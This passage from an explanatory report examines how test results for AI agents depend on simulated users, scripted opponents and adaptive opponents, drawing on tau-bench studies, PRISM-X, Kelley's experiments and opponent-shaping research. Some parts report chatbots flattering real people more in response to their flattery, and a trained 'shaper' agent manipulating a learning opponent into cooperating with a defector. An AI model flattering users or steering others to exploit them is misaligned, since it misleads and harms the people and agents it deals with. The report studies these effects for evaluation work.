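Testers can also misjudge which behavior the background players reward. One scenario in the eight-player prisoner's dilemma has seven background players who follow grim trigger but forgive the first defection. Leibo and colleagues thought the best plan was probably to cooperate until near the end. But the selfish V-MPO agents earned 33.3 points, while the prosocial ones earned 10.1. The selfish agents' low training scores suggest that they mostly defected.

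A likely reason is that seven partners who each forgive one defection give a visitor many chances to exploit them before they all retaliate. When Leibo and colleagues made the partners retaliate after a single defection, the selfish agents' score fell to 24.1, still well above the prosocial agents' 9.1. The scenario was meant to favor cooperation but may have favored defection, so a developer who chose agents by their scores in it could have ended up with the less cooperative ones.

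## Do scores earned with simulated users hold for real people?

In Melting Pot and Concordia, the background players stand in for other agents. Many commercial agents will deal with people instead. Recruiting customers for every test is slow and expensive, so developers often use a simulated user, a second language model instructed to play the customer.

τ-bench (tau-bench), a widely used benchmark from 2024, tests customer-service agents this way. It has 115 tasks set in an online shop and 50 at an airline. The agent gets a database, tools for changing it and the company's policies, while the simulated user gets a short instruction. As an example, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, give a customer who wants to exchange a keyboard for one with clicky switches and a thermostat for one that works with Google Home. If no suitable keyboard exists, the customer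 will exchange only the thermostat. The instruction also sets a manner, since the customer is detail-oriented. The agent earns a reward of 1 if the database ends up exactly as the task specifies and its messages contain the required information. Otherwise it earns 0.

A simulated user is only loosely scripted. The testers set the customer's goal and manner in advance, but a language model generates the words, which can differ from run to run. Unlike tit-for-tat, which plays the same way on any computer, a simulated customer also differs from one model to another, even when the instructions are the same.

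An agent's score depends on which model plays the customer. Seshadri and colleagues kept GPT-4o as the agent on the 115 shop tasks and changed only the customer model. The agent succeeded 67.0% of the time with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Two other customer models gave results in between.

### Real people on the same tasks

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) recruited 451 adults in the United States to play the customers in all 165 tasks, with three conversations per task. They also had 31 language models play the same customers. GPT-5.2 was the agent in every conversation.

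The agent succeeded in 63.6% of its conversations with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose models, reaching 77.8% with the most favorable ones. A developer who relied on one of the most favorable models would have overestimated the agent's success rate with people by about 14 percentage points.

The simulated customers were easier to serve. The table compares GPT-4o's messages with people's.

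| Share of the customer's messages that | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| have three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| contain a polite expression | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| express uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| suggest a different approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

In one task, a person returning an air purifier typed little more than a name and a postcode, and gave other details only when the agent asked. The conversation took eight turns, compared with three when GPT-4o played the customer. In another task, the agent opened the wrong flight booking. The person twice replied that it was the wrong reservation, while GPT-4o apologised and asked for help finding the right one.

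People knew they were talking to an AI system, which may have made them more curt. Players in economic games likewise tend to act more selfishly when they know they are playing against a computer. The comparison would still be fair, because an agent's real customers will often know they are talking to an AI too.

### An index of realism

Zhou, Sun and colleagues combine their measurements into a User-Sim Index, which runs from 0 to 100. It averages six scores. Four of them describe behavior: style, how the customer gives information, how they ask for clarification, and how they react to problems. Each behavior score averages several comparisons of this form:

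similarity = 100 × 2 min(M, H) / (M + H)

M is the simulator's figure and H is the figure for people. For GPT-4o's politeness, this gives 100 × 2 × 15.3 / (49.0 + 15.3), or about 48.

The fifth score measures whether the agent succeeds as often with the simulator as with people. The researchers sort tasks into five levels of difficulty and calculate the absolute difference between the two success rates at each level. The expected calibration error is the average of these differences, weighted by the number of tasks at each level. The index uses 100 minus that error in percentage points. The sixth score measures how closely the simulator's ratings of the agent match people's.

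Zhou, Sun and colleagues got an index of 92.7 when they compared groups of people with each other, while the best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. More capable models weren't reliably more realistic. Claude Opus 4 scored 59.2, below the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B at 69.5.

The index is a poor guide to whether a success rate will carry over, because most of it measures how the customer talks. GPT-5.1 has a fairly high index of 73.5, but its calibration error is 17.2 points. Claude 3.7 Sonnet has an index of only 60.3 and an error of 8.1 points, the same as the error between groups of people. A simulator can therefore write very differently from a real customer and still give a reasonable estimate of how often the agent succeeds. The calibration error alone is a better guide for developers who want that estimate.

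### Satisfied customers and correct databases

A simulated user may also rate the agent after the conversation. Zhou, Sun and colleagues gave people and models the same survey about the same conversations, and examined GPT-5.1's answers in detail. GPT-5.1 rated the agent 1.11 points more human-like than people did on a three-point scale. On a five-point scale, it rated willingness to use the agent again 0.83 points higher than people did. It was slightly stricter than people, by 0.15 points, about whether the agent had completed the task.

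τ-bench's own reward doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, but it had little relation to people's judgments. People considered the agent successful in 70.6% of the conversations that earned a reward of 0. They considered it unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of those that earned a 1. Ratings of efficiency, smoothness and overall quality were also nearly the same for both rewards.

The reward can be right even when it disagrees with the survey. An agent that correctly refuses a request against company policy can earn a 1 and leave the customer without what they wanted. Customers also can't see the database, so they may leave happy after the agent has changed the wrong order. But an exact match can penalise an agent for solving the problem in a way the task's designers didn't anticipate, and later audits found errors in some of the tasks. The reward and the survey measure different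 things, and a good result on one is weak evidence about the other.

### Which way the error goes

Seshadri and colleagues found that some scores earned with simulated users were too high and others too low. They chose 18 shop tasks at six levels of difficulty, based on how many of five runs, from none to all, GPT-4o had completed successfully with another GPT-4o as the customer. People from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria then each tried four of the tasks with the same agent.

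Simulation understated the agent's success with Americans on the hardest tasks and overstated it on moderately difficult ones. The agent had never succeeded on the hardest tasks with a simulated customer, but it succeeded 30.8% of the time with people. On moderately difficult tasks, its success rate was 60% with simulated customers and 39.0% with people.

This conflicts less with Zhou, Sun and colleagues' results than it seems to, because they averaged success rates over all levels of difficulty. Averaged the same way, the success rate in Seshadri and colleagues' sample is 50% with simulated users and 45.2% with Americans, so both studies found that simulation overstated success on average. Zhou, Sun and colleagues' calibration error ignores the sign of each gap, so it can't show whether simulation overstated success at some levels of difficulty and understated it at others.

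The way Seshadri and colleagues chose the hardest tasks may also partly explain the understatement on them. An agent that succeeds at a task 20% of the time will fail it five times in a row about a third of the time, so some tasks were probably in the 0% group by chance. The agent would have done better on those in a new set of runs, even with the same simulated customer. Running the 18 tasks again with that customer would have shown how much of the 30.8% was due to real people.

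Luck is a less likely explanation for the overstatement on moderate tasks. The agent succeeded on 67.8% of all shop tasks with this simulated customer, so its success rate on tasks that happened to score 60% should, if anything, rise slightly in a second set of runs, but it was much lower with people.

The size of the error also depends on what counts as a fair sample of people. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulated users, and blamed the user alone for 62.2% of the failures with people and 40.0% of those with simulated users. Zhou, Sun and colleagues kept only conversations in which another language model judged that the participant had played the role well and answered the survey responsibly. This removes careless participants but may also remove some of the confusion that real customers bring, in which case even their 63.6% is too optimistic.

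### Which people the simulator represents

Agents succeeded more often with some groups than with others. The American participants were either white speakers of Standard American English or Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. The table shows Seshadri and colleagues' results for each group. The simulated success rate was 50% in every comparison.

| Participants | Agent's success | Calibration error (points) |
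|---|---|---|
| Standard American English, all ages | 50.6% | 11.7 |
| African American Vernacular English, all ages | 39.4% | 20.3 |
| India, aged 18–34 | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| Kenya, aged 18–34 | 43.5% | 15.6 |
| Nigeria, aged 18–34 | 43.7% | 17.6 |

For speakers of Standard American English, the simulated average was almost exactly right, but only because errors at different levels of difficulty cancelled out. For speakers of African American Vernacular English, it was more than 10 points too high. The gap between the two groups was widest among people aged 55 and over (52.1% against 33.4%), though the 33.4% figure comes from only 22 people.

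The difference between the two American groups remained after the researchers adjusted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. But race and dialect always went together in this sample, so we can't tell whether the agent had trouble with the dialect itself.

The differences between countries are much less certain. Success rates did not differ significantly, and the calibration errors are based on about 40 people per country, or roughly 27 conversations at each level of difficulty. With so few conversations, chance alone would produce an error of about 5 points even if simulated users predicted people perfectly. The gap between Kenya and India is smaller than that.

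### Better instructions and human data

Zhou, Sun and colleagues tried to fix these problems by telling the simulator, GPT-5-mini, to act more like a person by revealing information gradually, varying its tone, pushing back and showing frustration. Across 50 tasks, the overall index fell from 70.9 to 64.6, and the calibration error rose from 18 to 29 points. Polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to people's 11%. But expressions of uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, compared with 6% for people, and signs of emotion became rarer instead of more common.

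Seshadri and colleagues tried a smaller change, asking the simulator to use polite expressions sparingly. The calibration error fell for speakers of African American Vernacular English and for Indians and Kenyans, but rose for speakers of Standard American English and for Nigerians. Eleven of the 18 tasks moved to another level of difficulty because their number of successful runs changed. Chance could explain many of those moves, since a task with a 50% success rate gives a different number of successes in a second set of five runs about three quarters of the time.

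Another option is to build the partner from records of real people. Carroll and colleagues tried this in 2019 with a version of the cooking game Overcooked, in which two cooks share a kitchen and must stay out of each other's way. Agents trained with copies of themselves did well with those copies but worse with people, and were outperformed with people by agents trained with a model that imitated recorded human games.

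Attempts to do the same for conversation have had mixed results. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) used 909 conversations between people and AI assistants about mathematics and writing. Ratings from trained simulators tracked people's ratings better than ratings from models that had only received instructions. This shows that training can make a simulator better at judging existing conversations, but not that the simulator would behave like a real customer.

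Trained simulators have so far done poorly as customers. Zhou, Sun and colleagues included four models that other researchers had trained to imitate users or behave more like people. The agent succeeded less often with each of the four than with real people, apparently because the simulators had trouble following the task. One sometimes opened the conversation by introducing itself as a customer service agent. At least three of the four are small, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, so the cause may be their size rather than their training.

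### Do rankings of agents survive?

Easy simulated customers may inflate some agents' scores more than others', which can change the ranking, as happened in the ten-round game when the mix of scripts changed. The inflation would do little harm if it were equal for every agent, because the best agent would still come first.

Neither τ-bench study can show how often this happens, because each tested people with only one agent. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 530 people from 52 countries talk to four versions of a chatbot and rank them, then asked GPT-4o to do the same in the role of each person, using that person's profile. The simulated users' overall ranking matched people's, with a correlation of 0.98 between the two sets of estimated strengths for the chatbot versions.

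Simulated users were much worse at predicting what any one person would prefer than at reproducing the overall ranking. A simulated user picked the same favorite as its human counterpart in 32.3% of cases, compared with 25% expected from guessing. People's own ratings and rankings agreed on a favorite 68.8% of the time. The overall ranking matched partly because Kirk and colleagues randomized the order of the chatbots. Simulated users ranked whichever chatbot came first at the top 44.9% of the time and the last one only 7.2% of the time, but this bias cancelled out over many trials. The study also compared only four chatbots, and people's final rankings did not clearly separate the top two.

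Simulated users also changed how the chatbots behaved. On a ten-point scale of flattery and undue agreement, simulated users averaged 3.41 and people 1.18. The chatbot tended to flatter more in its next reply after a person became more flattering, but less after a simulated user did. A test for flattery that uses simulated users could therefore show a chatbot holding back and miss how it and real people increase each other's flattery. Simulated users were also more alike than people were, and they avoided subjects such as abortion that people chose to discuss.

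With more agents, the rankings matched less well. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, ranked nine agents that build things for users, such as web apps, games and designs. One ranking used real users' reactions in about 1,000 sessions per agent. Six others each used a different simulator, which replayed a separate set of 351 sessions. The simulator that agreed best with real users had a Kendall correlation of 0.67, which corresponds to putting 30 of the 36 pairs of agents in the same order. The simulator with the highest overall score for realism and usefulness matched on only 26 pairs, and random guessing would match on 18 on average. These figures may be slightly too high, because the same language model interpreted the reactions of both real and simulated users, so any bias it had toward an agent would affect both rankings.

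Large differences between agents are therefore likely to hold for real people, but a simulated test is a weak basis for choosing between two agents with similar scores. One reason is that simulated users can be too easily satisfied. In an example from Zhou, Hsu and colleagues, the user wanted a logo and a banner for a YouTube channel. One agent produced both images, and another produced only text prompts for an image generator. The simulated user called both results "perfect".

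## What changes when the opponent learns or adapts?

A simulated user starts every conversation with no memory of the last one, and tit-for-tat opens every game by cooperating. Real customers remember how an agent treated them, and another company may retrain its agent on records of earlier dealings. In these cases, the tested agent's behavior in one encounter affects the opponent it faces in the next.

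Suppose an opponent cooperates in every round until it finishes a ten-round game with fewer than 20 points, and defects in every round after that. An agent plays five games against it.

| Agent's plan | First game | Each later game | Total over five games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defect every time | 50 | 10 | 90 |
| Cooperate every time | 30 | 30 | 150 |

Separate tests against an opponent that always cooperates and one that always defects would both favor defecting. But defecting earns 60 fewer points than cooperating over five games when the opponent adapts, because defecting in the first game makes the opponent switch from always cooperating to always defecting.

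A fifty-round test would reveal this, and we could write one here because we know the opponent's rule for changing. Nobody knows that rule for a person, or for a model that someone else will retrain. After the first game, the two agents in the table also face different opponents. The earlier limit on the error from a changed mix of opponents doesn't cover this, because it assumes both agents face the same mix.

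### How people change their partners

Kelley and Stahelski (1970), in *Social interaction basis of cooperators' and competitors' beliefs about others*, argued that competitors help to create the competition they see around them. Kelley's 1968 report, *Persuasive Communication in Functional Organizations*, describes one of their experiments that points to this conclusion. Players of a prisoner's dilemma first stated privately whether they intended to play strongly cooperatively, weakly cooperatively or non-cooperatively. The researchers then paired them in different combinations of these intentions and stopped the game several times to ask each player what the other intended.

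Cooperative players began to behave like their non-cooperative partners, who behaved much the same with any partner. Afterwards, the cooperative players in mixed pairs said they had found it harder than their partners did to keep to their intention, and they held their partners more responsible for how the game had gone. The non-cooperative players saw no such difference in responsibility.

Non-cooperative players also misjudged their cooperative partners, often assuming the partners' intentions were like their own. Kelley and Stahelski's explanation is that a competitor's partners usually end up competing, so the competitor concludes that everyone competes. A cooperator meets some people who return cooperation and some who don't, and so concludes that people vary.

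The original experiment supports only part of this. All its non-cooperative players had chosen to maximise their own scores, which makes them individualists rather than competitors. They also chose that goal for a single game, which is weaker evidence of a lasting disposition than a separate measure of social value orientation.

Later tests gave mixed results. Schlenker and Goldman (1978), in *Cooperators and Competitors in Conflict*, classified 158 people as cooperators or non-cooperators and paired them in games whose payoffs encouraged either cooperation or competition. Non-cooperators again expected others to compete and failed to recognise cooperative opponents. But in mixed pairs, both players' behaviour moved toward the other's, whereas in the original experiment only the cooperators had changed. In another experiment, with 70 women students, the original pattern appeared in a game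 similar to the first experiment's but not in one that gave players more ways to respond.

Bixenstine, Lowenfeld and Englehart (1981), in *Role enactment versus typology*, tested whether competitors' beliefs come from a lasting type. In an experiment with 784 students, they asked competitors to play the part of cooperators. Contrary to Kelley and Stahelski's account, people's views of others depended on the role they were playing at the time, not on their type.

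*Beliefs about the social orientations of others* (Aksoy and Weesie, 2012) found that individualists, not competitors, expected the least variety in other people's orientations. This contradicts the 1970 account but fits better with the original experiment, in which the non-cooperative players were individualists. The evidence that players change each other's behavior is stronger than the evidence that competitors form a lasting belief about everyone.

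A test against tit-for-tat reproduces only part of the behavior in the mixed pairs. Tit-for-tat retaliates immediately, while Kelley's cooperative players kept cooperating after getting nothing back more often than their non-cooperative partners did. This was the only measure he found that still distinguished the two groups. Tit-for-tat also can't reproduce the effect of a player carrying a lower opinion of people into the next game.

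### Three standards for a learning agent

In 2004, Rob Powers and Yoav Shoham proposed three standards for a learning agent. It should play nearly as well as possible against every opponent in a stated class, get good results with copies of itself, and earn close to a guaranteed minimum against any opponent.

A scripted test checks only part of the standard for a stated class of opponents. Suppose each player can cooperate or defect in each round, and the class contains every opponent whose move depends only on the previous round and involves no chance. Each opponent's rule specifies an opening move and a response to each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round, so there are 2⁵ = 32 rules. Always-cooperate, always-defect and tit-for-tat are three of them. If the opponents can also randomise, the number of rules is infinite.

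Tests against scripts can't show how a learning agent does with copies of itself, because the copies learn too. Even when the agent doesn't learn, its results with a copy can differ greatly from its results with a script, as they did for GPT-5.2 when its persona was in a table.

In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent can guarantee itself at least 1 point a round by always defecting. Tit-for-tat can't score below 9 in ten rounds, so it falls short of that guarantee by at most 0.1 points a round, and by less in longer games. We can work this out because we know tit-for-tat's rule. When we can't read an agent's rule, tests against scripted opponents can disprove a claimed minimum but can't prove it.

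All three standards are still weak when an agent meets a learning opponent outside the stated class. The agent would satisfy them by earning 1 point a round, even if it could have earned 3 by teaching the opponent to cooperate steadily.

### Steering what another agent learns

*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) tested whether one language-model agent can influence what another learns. Both agents used the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model and learned from rewards.

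An ordinary learner sees the rules and the result of the previous round. After each 20-round game, it updates to earn more points in such games, treating its opponent as fixed. The other agent, called a shaper, updates only once every five games, based on its total points from all five. Its prompt also includes a running count of the outcomes so far. Because the learner updates after every game, a move that loses the shaper points in the first game can still raise its total if it leads the learner to play in ways that earn the shaper more points later. Training then makes the shaper more likely to repeat that move.

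They played five games:

- The prisoner's dilemma had payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0.
- In matching pennies, one player wins a point from the other if their choices match and loses one if they differ.
- In chicken, going straight against a player who swerves earns 3 points to the other's 1. Both get 2 if both swerve and −5 if neither does.
- In the stag hunt, two players who both choose stag get 4 each. Choosing hare earns 3 if the other chooses stag and 1 if both choose hare, while a player who chooses stag alone gets 0.
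- In a modified prisoner's dilemma, the shaper received 6 points for mutual cooperation. The other player's payoffs stayed the same.

After training, each pair played another 100 games. The table gives average points per round.

| Game | Two ordinary learners | Shaper | Shaper's opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | −0.03 and 0.03 | 0.99 | −0.99 |
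| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |
| Modified prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 5.88 | 2.86 |

In the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, the shaper's opponent finished with far less than the 1 point it could have secured by always defecting. The opponent therefore failed to meet Powers and Shoham's standard of a guaranteed minimum, which could not be seen from its results with another ordinary learner.

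The shaper first cut its own cooperation sharply, then held it steady long enough to keep the opponent cooperating, and then slowly reduced it further. Opponents that started less cooperative needed a longer period of cooperation first, but shapers trained against them still averaged at least 3.95.

Using a saved copy of the trained opponent as a script would miss the shaper's achievement, which was getting the opponent to learn to cooperate with a defector. Any agent that always defected would score nearly 4 against that script.

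Shaping also helped both players when their interests allowed it. In the stag hunt, 90% of the runs with two ordinary learners ended with both choosing hare, while the runs with a shaper ended with both choosing stag. The ordinary learner had the same payoffs and way of learning in both versions of the prisoner's dilemma, but it finished with 0.10 in one and 2.86 in the other because its partner was trying to earn something different. A learner's results against one shaper may therefore be a poor guide to how it will do with a shaper that has a different disposition.

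A shaper rewarded for both players' points can still score poorly itself, though. Garcia Segura and colleagues considered a reward equal to the sum of those points. Cooperating then adds 2 points to the shaper's reward whatever the opponent does, so the shaper always cooperates, and the opponent does best by defecting.

The experiment shows that shaping is possible, but not that it is common or easy. The players were small models that answered with a single word or letter, without written reasoning. Garcia Segura and colleagues also adjusted the shaper's training settings for different games and opponents. They trained a new shaper for each opponent, so the results don't show that a shaper trained against one learner could steer another without further training.

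### Testing a revised agent against past opponents

When several agents change at once, it is hard to tell whether a revision to one of them helped. *Evolving in the Agent Jungle via History-Informed Opponent Awareness* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) studies groups of four language-model agents that each follow up to five written rules. After every generation of games, a language model proposes edits to each agent's rules. If an agent earns more after an edit, the edit may have been good, or edits to the other three may have made them weaker opponents.

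The OASE method saves the rules from every generation. It compares the old and new versions of an agent in 64 matched pairs of games. Within a pair, both versions face the same random events and the same saved opponents from the last eight generations. The new version replaces the old one only if it earns at least 0.005 more on average. Testing against only the latest opponents could favor an edit that exploits a temporary weakness but does badly against strategies from a few generations earlier.

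One of the games was an auction in which each of four bidders has a private value between 0 and 1, and the highest bidder wins and pays their own bid. If the other three bid 75% of their values, a bid of b wins with probability (b/0.75)³. The expected profit for someone with value v is then proportional to (v − b)b³, which is largest at b = 0.75v. So when everyone bids 75% of their value, no bidder can increase their expected profit by bidding differently.

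After 15 generations, the OASE agents' bids were on average 0.057 away from this benchmark, compared with 0.133 for agents that revised their rules from raw feedback without comparing versions. In a second game, where firms choose how much to produce, the distances were 0.065 and 0.077.

In the auction, OASE mostly kept agents from drifting away from the benchmark instead of bringing them closer. It accepted fewer than one edit per generation across the four agents, while the comparison agents accepted nearly four. Agents that never changed their rules might have done as well, but Zhang and colleagues didn't test any. OASE did more than prevent changes in the production game, where its agents' distance from the benchmark fell from 0.109 to 0.065.

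The saved opponents all came from the same model and the same starting rules, so an edit that works against them may fail against another company's agent. Saved opponents also no longer adapt, just like scripts, so the comparison shows which version does better against past opponents but not how each version would change future ones.

### Opponents trained to find a weakness

An agent can beat every standard opponent and still have a weakness that none of them exploits. Go programs stronger than any human player have lost to opponents trained specifically to beat them. Those opponents had learned to reach positions that the programs misjudged, though they were not strong players in general. Retraining a program on such games helped against the known attack, but newly trained opponents then found other ways to win.

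Zhang and colleagues ran a smaller test of this kind on their auction agents. They optimised a bidding policy against the final agents and measured how much more it earned than the agents' existing rules. The gain was 0.0101 against the OASE agents and 0.0486 against the comparison agents. The larger gain is almost equal to the 0.05 each bidder earns per auction on average when all four follow the 75% rule. A longer search might find bigger gains against either group.

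Even a fixed rule can exploit people by reacting to them. In other experiments in his 1968 report, Kelley had participants rely on a programmed partner to tell them which player a card favored. They could believe the partner or check the card, which reduced both players' earnings. One program lied only when the participant had recently doubted no more than a quarter of its claims to the reward. It appeared to earn more than programs that lied at a constant rate, but not more than one that never lied.

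### Why adaptive opponents make results harder to repeat

Adaptive opponents can reveal effects that scripts miss, but they also let chance influence the results in new ways. In the game of chicken, two ordinary learners averaged 2.00 points each across runs, but in every run one learned to go straight and finished with about 3 points, while the other learned to swerve and finished with about 1. The two players had the same model, payoffs and training method.

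Garcia Segura and colleagues tested whether extra information alone could explain the shaper's success by giving one ordinary learner a fuller record of the current game. In chicken, the learner averaged 2.60 and its opponent 1.38. This is weak evidence of a clear advantage because there were only five runs. The learner did better in four of them, and if each run were a fair coin flip, it would do at least that well 19% of the time. When the researchers relabeled the opponent's moves, which also changed how it played at the start, the learner averaged 1.00 and the opponent 3.00.

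The order of events also matters with people. In Kelley's card experiments, participants doubted a partner more overall if it lied at first and then became completely honest than if it was honest first and later lied at the same rate. Two agents could therefore respond differently to opponents that were equally honest on average, only because the opponents lied at different times.

Saved opponents avoid much of this problem because both versions of an agent can face exactly the same conditions. In the auction, matching the conditions cut the variance of the estimated difference to 50.3% of its unmatched value, so an unmatched test would need about twice as many games for the same precision. The remaining error still had a standard deviation of about 0.024, nearly five times the gain of 0.005 that OASE requires, so chance probably decided whether OASE accepted some of the edits.

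If an opponent keeps learning, the old and new versions of an agent can start against identical copies of it, but those copies may differ after their first update. Some of that difference comes from how each version played, which is a real effect of the revision that a scripted test leaves out. The rest is luck, and testers need many repeated runs to tell the two apart.

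## How can a test be designed so that its result holds across dispositions?

Nobody can test every agent against every opponent, so testers must choose a few of each that reveal as much as possible about the rest. The six steps below combine methods from psychology and machine learning. Each step has drawbacks, and none of the experiments described so far takes all six.

### 1. State the claim and the population it covers

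The claim that tit-for-tat draws more cooperation than always-cooperate can't be tested until the tester specifies who is playing against the two scripts. Suppose people follow an idealised version of the 1975 pattern, in which prosocials always cooperate with both scripts, individualists cooperate only with tit-for-tat, and competitors cooperate with neither. The table shows average cooperation in two groups with different mixes of these types.

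| Prosocials, individualists, competitors | With tit-for-tat | With always-cooperate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60%, 30%, 10% | 90% | 60% | 30 points |
| 20%, 50%, 30% | 70% | 20% | 50 points |

The second group has more individualists, so tit-for-tat's advantage grows from 30 to 50 points even though no individual behaves differently. A researcher who knows how often each type cooperates can calculate the average for any new mix by weighting each type's rate by its share.

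This reweighting assumes that behavior within each type stays the same, so it can correct for a different mix of people but not for a different game. If we use the cooperation rates from the Amsterdam experiment instead of the idealised ones, tit-for-tat draws 4 points less cooperation than always-cooperate from the first group and 9 points less from the second.

Reweighting also makes the result less precise. Suppose a researcher tests 100 people with the first mix and reweights the results to the second. The ten competitors then represent 30% of the population, so chance differences among them count three times as much. If people vary equally within each type, the reweighted average is only as precise as an average from about 56 people who already had the second mix.

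A claim about language models in general needs much more evidence than a claim about one model with one prompt, because the general claim covers many models that don't exist yet, and nobody knows how common each will be. Ye and colleagues make a similar point about simulations, where a claim about policy needs a stricter audit than an exploratory claim.

### 2. Choose scripts that separate the strategies in question

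As the example with four strategies showed, a script that defects twice and then cooperates can distinguish agents that look identical against always-cooperate. Scripts can also distinguish motives. Under the formulas for the three types, always-cooperate and tit-for-tat together are enough to identify all three. Adding always-defect doesn't help identify them, but it is a useful check on skill, because an agent that keeps cooperating with it may not have understood the game.

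Scripts that behave differently can still test the same thing. Defecting every time earns the most points against always-cooperate, always-defect and a script that moves at random, so an agent that can only defect would get a perfect result against all three. Adding tit-for-tat would expose this limitation. Adding grim trigger as well would reveal little more about such an agent, because the best plan against grim trigger is the same as against tit-for-tat.

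Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *ZSC-Eval*, automate this choice for games in which all players share one score, such as the cooking game Overcooked. ("ZSC" stands for zero-shot coordination, which means working with a partner without any practice together.) Their method has five stages:

1. Train many candidate partners on the game's score plus a random bonus or penalty for particular events. In Overcooked, an event might be putting an ingredient in a pot.
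2. Train a second agent alongside each candidate to earn the highest game score with it. This agent approximates the candidate's best response, meaning the best way to play with it.
3. Count how often each event happens when the best response plays with its candidate, and select a set of candidates for which these counts differ as much as possible.
4. Add earlier, less skilled versions of the selected partners.
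5. Divide the tested agent's score with each partner by the score of that partner's best response.

The third stage measures variety with a determinant. For two partners, if we scale each list of event counts to length 1, the determinant is 1 − c², where c is the overlap between the lists. The determinant is 0 if the best responses are identical and 1 if they share no events.

To check the method, Wang and colleagues ranked five training methods by how well the resulting agents played with people, then compared that ranking with rankings based on three kinds of artificial partner. The table gives the rank correlations for two kitchen layouts.

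| Artificial partners | Coordination Ring | Counter Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Selected by ZSC-Eval | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Trained to imitate people | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Trained with copies of themselves | 0.70 | 0.10 |

ZSC-Eval's ranking matched the human results at least as well as the alternatives' rankings did, but the evidence is limited. The same training method came last in every ranking, and a random order of the other four would reach a rank correlation of 0.90 or better one time in six, and 1.00 one time in 24.

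The choice of game matters as well as the choice of partners. In two commonly used layouts, the training methods produced similar results, and even agents that had practised only with themselves did well. The results differed more when Wang and colleagues used layouts that required more frequent interaction or added more recipes.

The main drawback of ZSC-Eval is that someone has to list the events that matter, and partners in real use may differ in ways nobody listed. Because all players share the same score, ZSC-Eval measures how well an agent adapts to its partner, not its motives. If an agent's score in the prisoner's dilemma were divided by the best possible score, an agent that cooperates with an always-cooperate partner would get only 60% (30 points out of 50), though it may not want to exploit its partner.

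### 3. Measure or assign dispositions, and cross them with every script

With people, researchers have to measure orientation and then recruit enough of each type. If only 3% of people are competitors, as in Murphy and colleagues' sample, researchers would have to screen about 1,000 people to find 30. Van Lange and Visser found 31 competitors among 180 students, so the number of people to screen depends heavily on the measure and on where researchers recruit.

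With artificial agents, researchers can assign a disposition. A persona in the prompt is the cheapest way but an unreliable one, since its format alone can change how much a model cooperates. For agents that learn from rewards, researchers can build the disposition into the reward. McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, did this with an angle similar to the one in the slider measure:

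actual angle = arctan (others' average reward / own reward)

training reward = own reward − w × |target angle − actual angle|

Each agent has a fixed target angle, and w sets how much that target matters. If an agent earns 10 points and the others average 5, its actual angle is 26.6 degrees. It would meet a target of 45 degrees if the others earned as much as it did, and a target of 0 if they earned nothing.

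The agents that McKee and colleagues call individualistic, which have a target angle of 0 degrees, therefore don't fit the definition used for people, in which an individualist is indifferent to what others earn. If such an agent earns 10 points and the others' average rises from 5 to 10, the actual angle rises to 45 degrees and the agent's training reward falls.

McKee and colleagues trained populations of 30 agents in Clean Up and in HarvestPatch, where a patch of apples never regrows once an agent eats its last apple. They then examined one mixed population in each game. Agents with higher targets cleaned the river more and were more likely to leave the last apple in a patch. But overall, the agents behaved somewhat more selfishly than their targets implied.

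Agents given the same target also did not always behave the same way. When every agent in HarvestPatch had a target of 90 degrees, a few agents collected most of the apples while the rest held back. On a scale where 1 means that everyone earned the same, these populations scored 0.29, compared with 0.97 when every target was 45 degrees. Researchers who assign a disposition therefore need to check how each agent behaves.

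In training, agents in mixed populations had a higher median score than agents in uniform ones. McKee and colleagues took this as a sign that the agents in mixed populations had learned more general strategies, but didn't test the agents with unfamiliar partners.

Madhushani, Leibo and colleagues (2023), in *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, ran such a test. They trained four agents with angles of −15, 0, 60 and 75 degrees, using a simpler formula:

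training reward = own reward × cos(angle) + others' average reward × sin(angle)

In this test, an agent at 0 degrees cares only about its own points. Madhushani and colleagues froze the four agents, trained a selfish agent to play with them, and tested it against ten held-out scripts, including tit-for-tat. They compared it with an agent trained only with selfish partners. For each script, the worst agent scores 0 and the best scores 1.

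| Game | Trained with four orientations | Trained with selfish partners |
|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt | 0.876 | 0.856 |
| Chicken | 0.696 | 0.745 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0.738 | 0.777 |

Training with varied orientations helped slightly in the stag hunt but not in the other two games. In the prisoner's dilemma, the selfish agent learned to defect against everyone, because none of its training partners changed their behavior in response to defection.

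The formula can explain why the partners didn't react. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, an agent that cooperates with a cooperator loses 2 points and gives its partner 3, which is worthwhile only if its angle is above 33.7 degrees. An agent that cooperates with a defector loses 1 point and gives its partner 4, which is worthwhile above 14 degrees. The agents at −15 and 0 degrees should therefore defect whatever their partners do, and those at 60 and 75 should always cooperate. In a single round, an agent at 25 degrees should cooperate with defectors and defect against cooperators.

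Agents meant to represent human prosocials, who do stop cooperating with a defector, probably need a term for equality in their reward.

Whether researchers measure dispositions or assign them, they should test every disposition against every script. Three dispositions and three scripts give nine combinations. If one combination is missing, nobody can reweight the results for its script without guessing the missing result.

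### 4. Estimate moderation directly

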